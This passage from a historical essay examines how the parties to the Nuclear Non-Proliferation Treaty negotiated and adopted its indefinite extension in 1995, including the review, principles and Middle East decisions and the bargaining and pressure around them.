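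Bunn's objection to a second conference appears to apply to a plan that needs a new vote for each period. Graham had been less concerned about this in 1989. He thought the conference could choose an unlimited succession of 25-year periods, with the parties meeting before each one to certify that the treaty was working and should continue.

The remaining proposals linked extension to conditions. One would have made each further period depend on specific actions by the nuclear-weapon states. Another, which PPNN calls the Venezuela option, would have had the parties repeat the whole Article X.2 decision later. A third would have adjourned the conference without a decision until the nuclear-weapon states had concluded particular disarmament agreements. Egypt refused to endorse any option without progress towards bringing Israel into the treaty. PPNN warned that such plans would create legal uncertainty,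 especially in the United States, where the Senate might insist on approving them.

The options differed most in what would happen if the parties later failed to agree:

| Option | Next decision on duration | If the parties then fail to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | None | The treaty continues |
| One fixed period | None that the text clearly allows | The treaty ends when the period does |
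| Rolling extension | Whether to stop before a new period begins | The treaty continues |
| Successive periods, each needing a vote | Whether to begin a new period | The treaty ends when the current period does |
| Extension linked to conditions | Whether the nuclear-weapon states have met the conditions | Depends on the wording of the condition |

### What a vote was worth

Bunn wrote that the non-nuclear states would have real bargaining leverage in 1995 for the first time since they had joined. A simple example with made-up numbers shows when a threat to refuse permanence would be worth taking seriously.

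Suppose a non-nuclear state loses 1 unit by refusing permanence, because it has to live with doubt about whether its neighbours will stay non-nuclear. Refusing also keeps open a one-in-two chance of winning a disarmament concession worth 3 units at the next renewal. That chance is worth 1.5 units, so the state gains 0.5 by refusing, and its threat to refuse is credible. If the chance is only one in four, it is worth 0.75 units, so refusing leaves the state 0.25 worse off, and the nuclear-weapon states can expect it to accept permanence in the end. The threat stops being credible when the chance falls below one in three.

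Suppose that a short extension would leave the nuclear-weapon states 4 units worse off. They should then be willing to make concessions of up to 4 units to avoid it. In the first case, the non-nuclear state would accept permanence in return for any concession above 0.5, so any concession between 0.5 and 4 would leave both sides better off. In the second, it would accept permanence without any concession, and the nuclear-weapon states would have no reason to offer one if they knew this.

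They could not be sure, however. Non-aligned diplomats at a preparatory meeting in May 1993 insisted they were not bluffing, and Bunn thought nobody would know how much Article VI mattered to developing countries until they had to vote. Uncertainty also harmed some countries more than others. If the harm were 2 units for a state with a dangerous neighbour, refusing would not be worthwhile even with a one-in-two chance of winning the concession (1.5 − 2 = −0.5). Such states had good reason to want a permanent treaty whatever the five did about disarmament.

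The threat was weaker for three other reasons. No single state could shorten the treaty, so the critics had to hold a majority together. Developing countries would gain less from ending the treaty if the main exporters of nuclear equipment kept their restrictions afterward. The nuclear-weapon states would lose much less than 4 units from a deadlock if Graham was right that the treaty would continue.

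But the nuclear-weapon states wanted more than a bare majority. Bunn feared that the losers of a close vote might "go home mad" and even withdraw. According to Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, American officials worried that a thin majority would not give the treaty enough moral and political authority. So a large minority had bargaining power, although it could not stop a majority from making the treaty permanent.

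PPNN's director, John Simpson, had a different worry. He wrote that almost all the parties wanted the treaty to survive, but that miscalculation in the last stages of the bargaining might cause it to end after a short extension. The example above contains the same danger, because a threat that is worth making when the other side will probably give way can still end badly if it does not.

### The setback of September 1994

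Britain, Russia and the United States began consulting on a common strategy in 1991, and France joined later. The preparatory committee for the 1995 conference met four times, in New York in May 1993 and January 1994, in Geneva in September 1994, and again in New York in January 1995.

Support for permanent extension looked strong at first. Early surveys by Canada and the United States found about 80 governments in favour. The treaty required a majority of all its parties, which would be 86 if there were 170 parties by the time of the conference, as Bunn estimated. A government's absence would therefore have the same effect as a no vote. If only 80 per cent of the parties came, the winning option would need more than 60 per cent of those present.

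The third preparatory meeting, in Geneva from 12 to 16 September 1994, went badly for the Western states. Rauf and Johnson call it a "strategic calamity" and attribute it to skilful diplomacy and procedural manoeuvring, particularly by Iran and Mexico. Rauf was on the Canadian delegation to the 1995 conference, and Johnson attended it for a non-governmental group. The Acronym Institute calls the meeting a "near debacle" in which Iran outmanoeuvred the West.

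The non-aligned states circulated a paper asking the nuclear-weapon states to reaffirm that they would eliminate their weapons completely, and calling for a target date. Iran also wanted German companies to complete two power reactors they had begun at Bushehr before the Iran–Iraq war, and believed that American pressure was preventing them. In October the United States agreed to arrange similar reactors for North Korea, whose compliance with inspections was in serious doubt. PPNN noted that Iran, which inspectors had not found in breach of anything, could complain that this was contradictory.

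Low attendance at the meeting also raised a practical problem. The NPT Preparatory Committee's official report, *Preparatory Committee for the 1995 Conference*, lists 89 participating states. The treaty had 166 parties at the time, so a majority was 84. If attendance in New York had been no better, almost every government in the room would have had to support the same option.

*Third PrepCom highlights uncertainties*, in *Arms Control Today*, reported that indefinite extension had gone from seeming assured to "considerably less certain" within a few months ("PrepCom" is short for preparatory committee). Selezneva writes that Washington now counted only 50 to 60 supporters. *The Politics of NPT Extension*, dated 16 October 1994, was less pessimistic. It considered consensus unlikely but a simple majority achievable with sustained diplomatic effort. It also reported growing momentum for a single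 25-year extension, partly because some non-aligned states doubted that the United States and its allies were firm about permanence.

The supporters of permanence disagreed about how to recover. Russia wanted to hold the vote on the first day of the conference, before the review. In December it suggested the nuclear-weapon states draft a short resolution with no preamble, to leave less to argue about. Only Britain agreed. The United States feared the non-aligned states would respond with a joint resolution and get it voted on first, and it wanted time to persuade undecided governments. Russia thought the non-aligned states were too divided to produce a joint text. Canada recommended winning over the critics one at a time, and Russia eventually accepted this approach.

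American officials also had to reassure their own side. At the fourth preparatory meeting, in January 1995, Graham denied press reports that Washington was not firmly committed to indefinite extension and, according to a United Nations record, distributed a copy of his statement to the delegations. A working group settled many of the disputes over the conference's rules. But according to Rauf and Johnson, Canada concluded after the meeting that indefinite extension still lacked a majority and that support was growing too slowly. It listed 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against indefinite extension and 27 leaned towards it.

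An undated assessment from the eve of the conference, archived as *The NPT Extension Conference* (2023), estimated that most parties favoured indefinite extension but warned that undecided states might still support another option. It added that the final count might not be clear until the last moment.

### The security assurances of April 1995

The non-nuclear states received one concession before the conference opened. They had long asked for two kinds of security assurance. A positive assurance is a promise to help a victim of nuclear attack or threats, and a negative assurance is a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state.

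In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave positive assurances in statements accompanying Security Council Resolution 255. They promised to call an emergency meeting of the Council but kept their vetoes, and some governments thought this only repeated what the UN Charter already required. In 1978 all five nuclear-weapon states gave negative assurances in separate statements, with different conditions in each except China's, which was unconditional.

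The non-aligned states asked all five nuclear-weapon states for a common, legally binding promise, without reservations, that covered at least every non-nuclear party to the NPT. At the 1990 review, Egypt proposed a stronger version of Resolution 255 and Nigeria proposed a treaty on negative assurances. The existing assurances did not change for another five years.

On 5 and 6 April 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states sent new national statements to the UN Secretary-General. China repeated its unconditional negative assurance. The other four brought theirs broadly into line with one another and kept an exception for an attack by a non-nuclear state acting together with a nuclear-weapon state. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, which took note of the statements and covered both positive and negative assurances. The permanent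 members undertook to bring any nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear party to the Council's attention immediately. The resolution also provided for technical, medical and humanitarian help to victims and for possible compensation from the aggressor.

This met only some of the demands. The assurances covered the treaty's non-nuclear members, and four of the five nuclear-weapon states now used similar language, but they were still separate national statements with reservations. Some diplomats argued that a Security Council resolution made the promises legally binding, even though they were not in a treaty. According to CSSS JMCNS, the Western nuclear-weapon states would not go further because they thought some uncertainty about their response helped to deter attacks, and because they did not want to rule out using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that threatened them with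 chemical or biological ones.

The timing suggests that the approaching vote had some effect, because the five had made no comparable change since 1982, when France widened its promise. But much of the policy was already in place, which weakens this evidence. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States had given similar assurances to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in return for the removal of Soviet weapons from their territory. Resolution 984 was also a fairly small concession, because it did not require any of the five to give up warheads.

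Many non-nuclear states called the resolution an important and encouraging step, but said it did not address their main concerns. When the conference opened on 17 April, they were still asking for an unconditional, legally binding agreement.

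## How the conference reached permanence, April–May 1995

The conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 17 April 1995, with 175 of the treaty's 178 parties taking part. Supporters of indefinite extension needed 90 votes for a majority, and only 89 parties had come to the preparatory meeting in Geneva the previous September. The higher turnout in New York meant they no longer had to worry much that absent governments would cost them that majority.

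Estimates from the weeks before put them somewhat short of that. Selezneva cites a count by the Campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which listed 79 governments in favour, 37 leaning that way, 40 against or leaning against, and 19 undecided. In March Russia's foreign intelligence service counted 70 in favour and another 38 that would accept permanence on certain conditions.

According to Selezneva, Russia's Security Council told its delegation to seek indefinite extension and, failing that, rolling periods of 25 years. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an assessment published four months after the conference, reports instead that the United States may have had this fallback and that Russia was adamantly against it. On either account, one of the two governments might have settled for a rolling extension if the non-aligned states had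 united behind it in time.

### The opening positions

In the general debate, 116 governments gave their views. Rauf and Johnson count about 80 that backed indefinite extension "in one way or another", 10 that opposed it (seven of them Arab), and seven that supported alternatives. The rest did not commit themselves. Nigeria still wanted a single fixed period, Venezuela proposed a 25-year term that could roll over, and Egypt and Syria suggested suspending the conference and meeting again later.

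A favourable speech did not commit a government to vote for indefinite extension. Christopher Westdal, Canada's ambassador for disarmament, put the number of governments publicly supporting it at only 30 by the end of the first week, presumably because he was counting firmer commitments. Susan Welsh, an adviser to the Kyrgyz delegation, interviewed him and other delegates during the last week of the conference and just afterwards. Their answers, published in *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995), are valuable because they date from before anyone knew how the bargain would turn out.

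Jayantha Dhanapala, Sri Lanka's ambassador to the United States, presided over the conference. He met uncommitted delegations one by one and concluded that most parties would accept a permanent treaty, but only with further commitments on disarmament. He called this "indefinite extension plus". He was also convinced that a vote would weaken the treaty.

The four nuclear-weapon states campaigning for permanence (all but China) had prepared for a vote. The Acronym Institute describes their plan as a confrontation followed by a majority decision, after which they would repair relations with the losers. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) contains the transcript of a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam where former officials and scholars reviewed the conference using archive documents. Onderco and Nuti found that Western governments had worked hard on lobbying and voting tactics but had hardly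 discussed what to offer their opponents, although an internal American debate had concluded in November 1994 that some concessions would be necessary.

The parties had not agreed on how to vote, either. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, and the supporters of permanence wanted an open one. Indonesia's ambassador, Nugroho Wisnumurti, told Welsh that the supporters were not sure of getting the same majority in secret. In a secret ballot, a government that had promised Washington its vote could break the promise unobserved. The argument lasted until 10 May, when the conference adopted its rules of procedure, though by then few delegates expected to use them.

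### South Africa's proposal

South Africa had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. Its first democratic government, under Nelson Mandela, was less than a year old when the conference opened. When its January proposal for a form of rolling extension failed to win over the other non-aligned states, the government decided to back permanent extension.

The United States and Russia had both lobbied South Africa. President Clinton spoke to Mandela directly, as did Colin Powell, a former US national security adviser. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Deputy President Thabo Mbeki a month before the conference, promising American support for stronger reviews but warning that the reviews should not put the treaty at risk or "cloud its duration".

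Peter Goosen, a South African diplomat, told Welsh the government's reasons. His colleagues had judged the treaty largely successful, since it had been violated only twice in 25 years and South Africa felt safer under it than it had with nuclear weapons. They wanted to press the nuclear-weapon states to comply without endangering the treaty. Legal conditions could end the treaty if those five states failed to meet them, and amendments were too difficult, so the new obligations would have to be politically but not legally binding, with states still expected to honour them. South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, proposed in his opening speech that the conference adopt a set of principles, which future reviews could use as a yardstick, and strengthen the reviews.

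Accounts differ on who wrote this proposal. At Rotterdam Sven Jurschewsky, who had planned Canada's strategy, traced it to a conversation with Goosen at a pool table near Southampton, during a PPNN seminar. He said the two of them had drafted the principles the day before the conference opened. Abdul Minty, who had been a senior foreign policy figure in South Africa's new government, replied that the country's diplomats had no authority for such talks and that the principles came from an internal debate he had led. Harald Müller, a German scholar who advised his government, also remembered discussions at the seminar.

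Goosen had told Welsh in 1995 that his government developed the principles internally in Pretoria and the plan for reviews in consultation with other countries. The Canadian and South African accounts may both be largely true. South Africa's career diplomats, many of whom had served under apartheid, had little contact with the new political leadership and kept their cooperation with Canada quiet. Non-aligned governments would probably have trusted the text less if they had thought it was partly Canadian.

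### The President's Consultations

Early in the second week, Dhanapala gathered about 25 delegations in a private group known as the President's Consultations. It included the five nuclear-weapon states, the leaders of the political groups, and the most active non-aligned governments. South Africa supplied the drafts, including a list of 23 principles. Members were supposed to report back to their political groups, but most of the 175 delegations had no part in the wording.

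Adolfo Taylhardat, the head of Venezuela's delegation, argued against adopting new principles, because the treaty already had some and new ones would become "petrified". He wanted goals that each review could update. He recalled that the nuclear powers rejected the word "monitor" when someone suggested it for the reviews. But he persuaded the group to speak of "strengthening" the reviews instead of "enhancing", which he considered a cosmetic term.

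Indonesia obtained more. Its foreign minister arrived in New York, reopened a text on reviews that the group had already settled, and had it strengthened. Indonesia also pressed for the principles to become a formal decision instead of a statement. According to Onderco and Nuti, Indonesia asked for preparatory meetings modelled on the review conferences. The Americans did not object, but Russia worried that governments would use the meetings to negotiate new obligations.

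The five nuclear-weapon states mainly wanted to keep out a timetable for disarmament and any wording that made the treaty's duration depend on their conduct, and they succeeded on both. Onderco writes in his introduction that the leading powers made "significant concessions", but the former officials agreed that the principles contained nothing the five considered unacceptable. Thomas Graham, who had led the American campaign, said in a separate interview that he could not remember anything in them that was a big problem for the United States.

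Washington had been willing to go further and consider making its negative security assurances legally binding, but it never needed to offer this. China's refusal to change its own position might have prevented a joint promise anyway. Mexico's Marín Bosch told Welsh at the time that the non-nuclear states "could have gotten much more". He blamed divisions among the non-aligned states and the dominance of the United States.

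### Canada's list and the Bandung meeting

While this group negotiated, Canada collected signatures. The Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov had suggested in Geneva on 21 March that the supporters of permanence find a way to prove how many they were. On 6 April Britain supplied a one-sentence draft decision, citing Article X.2, that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". The Western and Eastern European governments and Russia agreed to put it forward and asked Canada to keep the list of sponsors. Selezneva also writes that Washington and Moscow chose Canada only after the general debate made them nervous. Rauf and Johnson give dates for the earlier meetings, so their version is probably more reliable.

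Canada opened the list on 19 April and aimed to have at least 90 signatures by 6 p.m. on 5 May, the deadline for proposals. Westdal told Welsh that he expected to win through momentum rather than by compromising on duration. Once a majority was visible, a government that stayed outside would risk isolation and gain little. He also aimed to weaken the critics' influence within the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had about 110 members.

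The movement's ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April. Its leading members finally agreed there on the 25-year rolling extension, but the full meeting did not approve it.

Early reports blamed South Africa for the movement's failure to agree. The Acronym Institute found little evidence for this and said Benin had led the opposition to a rolling extension, backed by many other African states. It suggested that rivalry between French- and English-speaking countries might have played a part. Selezneva reports that French diplomats had lobbied Benin, and Taylhardat told Welsh that governments under outside pressure had blocked the agreement. Onderco gives South Africa a larger role. He writes that other members criticised it heavily at Bandung, but that its insistence on permanence kept the movement from taking a position against permanence. Benin may have led the opposition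 in the room, but a rolling extension would have been harder to resist if Mandela's government had still been asking for one.

After Bandung, non-aligned governments no longer had a common position. Canada's draft for indefinite extension had 65 sponsors by 1 May and reached the legal majority of 90 on 4 May. Canada submitted it the next day with 103 sponsors, and the Philippines joined from the floor. By 11 May it had 111. Indonesia and ten other states submitted a rival draft for rolling 25-year extensions, which gained only three more sponsors, for a total of 14.

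These numbers are only a rough measure of support. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland favoured permanence but delayed signing because they feared that an early majority would let its leaders force the decision through before the talks on principles and reviews finished. Westdal said that several Arab and African states also favoured it but stayed off the list out of respect for Egypt and South Africa. South Africa did not sign because it wanted to remain a mediator.

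The third draft came from Mexico. Its first version contained a long list of disarmament measures and left the duration blank. Marín Bosch told Welsh that by the end of April opposing indefinite extension would have been "tantamount to political suicide", so the revised version accepted it and kept the measures. Mexico did not look for sponsors. The Acronym Institute thought that many governments, including some on Canada's list, liked the Mexican draft, and that a choice between the two drafts might have been awkwardly close for Canada if the talks on principles had collapsed. It guessed that Mexico had only wanted to make sure those talks were serious.

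### The formula that avoided a vote

After 4 May the critics could no longer limit the treaty's duration, but they could still insist on a vote. Wisnumurti told Welsh that more than 38 non-aligned states opposed indefinite extension until the last minute, and that a vote might have produced 38 abstentions and votes against. Rauf and Johnson thought that as many as a third of the parties needed the accompanying decisions before they would accept permanence quietly. Extension over the objections of 40 or 50 members would have been legally secure, but the treaty's supporters wanted broader acceptance.

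The critics did not want a vote either. They would have lost it, and Wisnumurti said a divided result would have damaged a treaty they valued. This weakened their threat to insist on a vote, but the threat was still enough to win improvements to the texts.

Dhanapala waited until the group had agreed on the principles and the reviews before he presented his own text on duration. The group debated it for three and a half days. Ben Sanders, an adviser who knew many of the delegates from PPNN, played a key part in the drafting. The final text stated that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely, as Article X.2 required. A government that disagreed with the majority could still accept this as a statement of fact. For the same reason, Dhanapala spoke of a decision "without a vote" and avoided the word "consensus".

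Taylhardat found this illogical. He told Welsh that one could turn a majority into a consensus, but that it made no sense to reach a consensus that a majority existed. His objection has some force, because the formula recorded no support beyond the existing majority. But the formula was useful because it spared the states outside that majority from having to say yes or no.

The wording that linked the extension to the other decisions was just as delicate. Indonesia wanted the extension decision to refer to them, and its preamble did, but the nuclear-weapon states made sure the reference did not read as a condition. According to the participants at Rotterdam, the drafters replaced a single line naming the three decisions with three separate lines so that nobody could infer that one depended on the others.

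### The Middle East resolution

Unlike the other non-aligned critics, Egypt and the other Arab states were concerned mainly with Israel. A permanent treaty would bind Israel's neighbours for ever, while Israel stayed outside with nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. Egypt had accepted before the conference that it probably could not stop indefinite extension, so it decided to gain what it could from the negotiations.

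Late on 9 May, 14 Arab states proposed a resolution that named Israel. The United States refused to single out Israel, arguing that this might harm the Middle East peace process. Egypt's Mohammed Shaker told Welsh that the Americans offered to accept a mention of Israel if the text also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the Arab states that had not joined the treaty. Those three had no nuclear facilities and did not want to be named.

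Egypt had leverage because others wanted to avoid a vote. It would accept votes on both the extension and the Middle East resolution, or on neither, so a vote on the resolution would require a vote on permanence. The Americans bypassed the Egyptian delegation and appealed to President Hosni Mubarak and his adviser Osama el-Baz, without success. The talks also involved President Clinton, who was in Moscow.

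The compromise left out Israel's name. It expressed concern about unsafeguarded facilities in the region and cited a committee report that identified them, so that, as Shaker put it, anyone who knew the subject would understand. The Arab states could not agree to sponsor it. Shaker said they asked the three depositary states to do so to make them responsible for carrying it out. In the account given at Rotterdam, the United States decided on this after Egypt declined to sponsor a text that did not mention Israel, and Britain and Russia agreed to co-sponsor it before seeing the wording. The two accounts agree on why Egypt would not sponsor the text but differ over who proposed that the depositary states do so.

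On the morning of 11 May Iran, which opposed the peace process, objected to the resolution's endorsement of it. The objection delayed the final meeting by almost two hours. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows Dhanapala opening the meeting at 12.10 and joking that he had waited until after high noon to intensify the drama.

He noted that a majority existed and asked whether anyone objected to adopting the three decisions without a vote. Nobody did. He then asked the delegates to waive the rule giving them 24 hours to study a new proposal, since the Middle East text had reached them that morning and only in English. He read out an amendment saying that "other efforts", as well as the peace process, contributed to a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. This was probably meant to satisfy Iran, which let the resolution pass but recorded its reservations.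 The meeting, including the speeches that followed, took an hour and forty minutes.

In those speeches, several delegates came close to rejecting the extension. Malaysia's delegate said that it did "not have the consensus of the Conference" and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria said it could not support permanence. Egypt and Syria said they could not agree to it while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Jordan still preferred the rolling extension but had deferred to the majority. Iran called the outcome a "conditional indefinite extension", the reading that the nuclear-weapon states had tried to exclude. Westdal, for Canada, celebrated "permanence with accountability".

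### Pressure and persuasion

Critics complained that the majority was not freely given. Wisnumurti told Welsh that the American delegation had lobbied non-aligned governments for a year and a half, that members of the European Union had done the same in their own spheres of influence, and that even some smaller Western countries thought the pressure was too strong. Taylhardat called the decision "extracted by force". He said the usual method was simply to remind a country in economic difficulty, "You better think of what we do for you."

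The evidence of US pressure is strongest for Mexico and Venezuela, both of which depended on American help in 1995. Washington had lent Mexico $20 billion early that year. Marín Bosch told Welsh that as far as he knew nobody had linked this aid to the treaty, although Graham had hinted that permanence would help nuclear cooperation between Mexico and the United States. In September 1995 the Acronym Institute could report only a rumour that governments had come under pressure to neutralise the two ambassadors. Graham later admitted that the United States had tried to have Marín Bosch removed. The Rotterdam participants concluded that the White House had asked Mexico's leaders to silence their ambassador and Venezuela's to replace theirs.

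Marín Bosch stayed, and Mexico never campaigned for its draft. Venezuela went from proposing a 25-year extension to sponsoring the Canadian text, and Taylhardat stepped down. He said his government had already dropped its own proposal after Bandung, and that he could have accepted silence, but that signing Canada's list was "a question of dignity". Some of the former officials at Rotterdam said he was opposed because he had wanted to be president of the conference. None of them came from Venezuela, Mexico or Indonesia, and several had worked for the governments that wanted him out of the way.

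Russia also applied pressure, mostly to its neighbours. Selezneva reports that Ukraine wanted security assurances written into the one-sentence Canadian draft. Russia refused, because other governments would then have proposed their own amendments, and it had to work hard to get Ukraine's signature. It also pressured Moldova and Azerbaijan.

Westdal accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure but denied that threats or bribes had decided the result. In his experience, most governments resisted pressure from both the nuclear-weapon states and the non-aligned leaders. Rauf and Johnson take a middle position. They describe the pressure as heavy at times, but think most states had concluded for their own reasons that they wanted a permanent treaty or something close to it. The repeated official approaches irritated governments that had already decided in favour.

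Nobody can test the claim that a secret ballot would have gone the other way. Canada ended with 21 more sponsors than it needed, so at least 22 would have had to defect, with no votes from non-sponsors that favoured permanence to replace them. That seems unlikely, though not impossible. Estimates from before the conference, with 79 states in favour and 37 leaning that way, also suggest a majority was within reach, but they followed more than a year of American lobbying. The evidence of pressure better explains why the opposition had no effective leader, and why some governments sponsored a text they disliked, than why permanence had a majority. If Mexico had been free to campaign for its own draft, it might have secured a permanent treaty with stronger commitments attached.

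### The missing final declaration

The conference still had to finish reviewing how the parties had carried out the treaty. Three main committees had been working on this since April. The committees on safeguards and peaceful nuclear energy had nearly finished their reports, but the committee on disarmament, under Isaac Ayewah of Nigeria, had a text full of disputed passages. The nuclear-weapon states wanted the conference to welcome recent arms reductions without criticising their failure to do more, and they rejected any timetable. Most delegations had sent their senior diplomats to the President's Consultations, leaving junior officials to argue over disarmament.

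Western governments were divided on this as well. Sweden and Ireland had called for a timetable, and once the extension was safe, Canada, Australia and Japan joined those urging the nuclear-weapon states to compromise. According to Rauf and Johnson, Britain and France in particular saw little reason to compromise because they had already secured the extension. Both sides rejected a suggestion to copy the disarmament language from the principles that every party had accepted the day before.

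Some non-aligned governments then told Dhanapala privately that they could not agree to a declaration without stronger language on disarmament. He tried and failed to persuade the nuclear-weapon states to change their position, and closed the conference late on 12 May. The parties attached the committees' reports to the conference documents, but without the authority of an agreed declaration.

Participants disagree about who was at fault. A participant in the Rotterdam discussion claimed that Ayewah had deliberately prevented agreement in his committee. The Acronym Institute thought that his heavy-handed chairing had made matters worse, but that the differences were too large for any chair to bridge easily. Westdal blamed exhaustion, a lack of will and "bruised feelings". Wisnumurti blamed the same confrontation over disarmament that had wrecked earlier reviews, and said it was more bitter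 this time.

Resentment alone does not explain the failure, since reviews had also collapsed in 1980 and 1990, when nobody was deciding the treaty's future. But it helps explain why governments that had let the extension pass on Thursday would not accept even the same words on disarmament on Friday. Blocking the declaration was the only protest left to them, and unlike blocking the extension, it would not endanger a treaty they wanted to keep.

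## What the four adopted texts say and what they bind

The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) contains the four texts that the parties adopted on 11 May. Decision 1 changed the review process, Decision 2 listed principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament, and Decision 3 extended the treaty indefinitely. The fourth text is a resolution on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Only Decision 3 clearly binds every party in law. Diplomats usually call the other three politically binding.

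### Decision 1: the review process

Before 1995 a majority of the parties had to request each review conference, and the preparatory meetings dealt mainly with rules and management. In Decision 1 the parties agreed to hold a conference every five years, with the next in 2000, and gave the preparatory committee substantive work. From 1997 it would meet in each of the three years before a conference, normally for ten working days, with a fourth session in the conference year if necessary. The committee would consider "principles, objectives and ways" to promote full implementation of the treaty and universal membership, including those in Decision 2, and make recommendations to the conference.

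The parties kept the three main committees, on disarmament, safeguards and peaceful uses, but allowed each to set up subsidiary bodies on specific issues. A subject such as security assurances could then have its own meetings instead of sharing time in a general debate. They also agreed that review conferences "should look forward as well as back", so each conference would evaluate what the parties had done since the last one and identify where and how they should make further progress.

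Westdal called the outcome "permanence with accountability". In his speech, he compared the reviews to visiting the dentist four years out of every five and said that they would make all the parties more accountable, not only the nuclear-weapon states. The review conferences can identify a state's failures, but Decision 1 gives them no power over that state. Mexico's delegate accurately described reporting on compliance as an opportunity for the nuclear powers, since Decision 1 does not require any government to submit a report.

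Decision 1 also did not change the parties' habit of working by consensus, which had already left two reviews without a declaration. Rauf and Johnson suggested that future conferences publish a factual account of where the parties disagreed, along with any recommendations they could agree on. They warned that the new sessions might weaken some states' commitment to the treaty if they only repeated old arguments.

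### Decision 2: the principles and objectives

Decision 2 has 20 numbered paragraphs under seven headings: universality, non-proliferation, nuclear disarmament, nuclear-weapon-free zones, security assurances, safeguards, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Twelve paragraphs cover safeguards and peaceful uses, and two cover disarmament.

In the first of those two, the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed their commitment under Article VI to negotiate in good faith. The second contains a three-part "programme of action". The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, was to complete a comprehensive test-ban treaty "no later than 1996", and the nuclear-weapon states were to exercise "utmost restraint" until the treaty entered into force. Negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) were to have an "immediate commencement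 and early conclusion". The nuclear-weapon states were also to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons globally, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them.

The programme's opening sentence describes these measures as "important" for carrying out Article VI, but no government explicitly undertakes to achieve them. The 1996 deadline applies only to finishing the negotiations, and the treaty could take effect years later. The NPT parties also did not control the Conference on Disarmament, which had to meet the deadline. It works by consensus, and its members included India and Pakistan, which were not in the NPT.

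"Utmost restraint" was weaker than the testing moratoria that four of the five nuclear-weapon states already had in place. The promise of "systematic and progressive efforts" has no numbers or dates, so almost any reduction could count as keeping it, and no particular delay would clearly break it.

Some delegates described the programme in stronger terms than its wording supports. Mexico spoke of a formal agreement to conclude a test ban in 1996 with no exceptions. Japan welcomed the decision and said no state should conduct nuclear tests. Iran expected the agreement on security assurances to lead quickly to negotiations on a binding treaty, but the parties had agreed only that further steps "should be considered" and "could" take that form. Indonesia referred to a prohibition of attacks on civilian nuclear facilities, but according to Decision 2, such attacks endanger nuclear safety, raise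 serious concerns about the application of international law, and could warrant action under the UN Charter. The delegates may have wanted to put a generous reading on the record, but their speeches also suggest that governments understood the nuclear-weapon states' promises differently.

The paragraphs on safeguards are more exact. States without the inspection agreements required by Article III were to bring them into force "without delay". Exporters were to require non-nuclear-weapon states seeking new supplies of nuclear material and equipment to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, and to make a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Anyone can check whether an exporter has signed a new contract with a country that does not meet these conditions. Kimball and Rydell (2020) note in *The NPT in 1995* that India and Pakistan had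 been trying to avoid this requirement. The parties set fairly clear standards for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their standards for disarmament were vague, apart from the test ban.

### Decision 3 and the Middle East resolution

Decision 3 consists of a preamble and one operative sentence. In the preamble, the parties state that they have reviewed the operation of the treaty, although the next day they failed to agree on a declaration about it. They also affirm the need for full compliance and universal membership, and emphasise Decisions 1 and 2. In the operative sentence, they decide that, as a majority exists for indefinite extension, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". That sentence contains no conditional phrase such as "provided that" or "as long as", and no date for reconsidering the extension.

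The indefinite extension applied to every article of the treaty, including Article VI. Bangladesh's delegate gave this as perhaps the most telling reason for supporting the extension. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), he argues that extending the treaty indefinitely also extends its legal obligations indefinitely, so every party stays accountable. This is legally correct, but Article VI had no deadline before or after the extension.

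In the Middle East resolution, the parties called on all states in the region outside the treaty, "without exception", to join as soon as possible and accept full-scope safeguards. They asked all states in the region to take "practical steps in appropriate forums" towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and to avoid measures that would prevent one. They also asked all NPT parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to make their "utmost efforts" to ensure that the states of the region established the zone soon.

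The resolution sets no deadline and does not provide for a conference, a coordinator or progress reports. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored it, but it gives them no task beyond those it gives all the nuclear-weapon states. Lebanon's delegate objected that the resolution was unsuited to its purpose because Israel was not a party to the NPT. Syria's delegate said it would be "devoid of any meaning" unless Israel joined the treaty and accepted inspections.

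The main promises vary in how easily a later conference could judge them:

| Promise | Date | Who must act | Test of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review conferences (Decision 1) | Every five years, next in 2000 | All parties | The conference meets |
| Substantive preparatory sessions (Decision 1) | From 1997, in the three years before each conference | All parties | The sessions meet, but there is no measure of their results |
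| Test-ban treaty (Decision 2) | Negotiations complete by the end of 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | A finished treaty text |
| "Utmost restraint" on testing (Decision 2) | Until the test ban enters into force | Nuclear-weapon states | None |
| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons (Decision 2) | "Immediate" start, "early" conclusion | Not named | Talks begin, then produce a treaty |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce weapons (Decision 2) | None | Nuclear-weapon states | None |
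| Further security assurances (Decision 2) | None | Not named | None, since the parties need only consider them |
| Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply (Decision 2) | All new supply arrangements | Exporters, by implication | No new contracts with states that lack them |
| Remaining Middle East states join the NPT (resolution) | "As soon as possible" | Those states | They join and accept inspections |
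| Middle East zone (resolution) | "Early" | States of the region, with help from all parties | A verifiable zone exists |

Of the promises on disarmament and the Middle East, only the test ban combines a calendar date, a named body and a clear test.

### What binds in law

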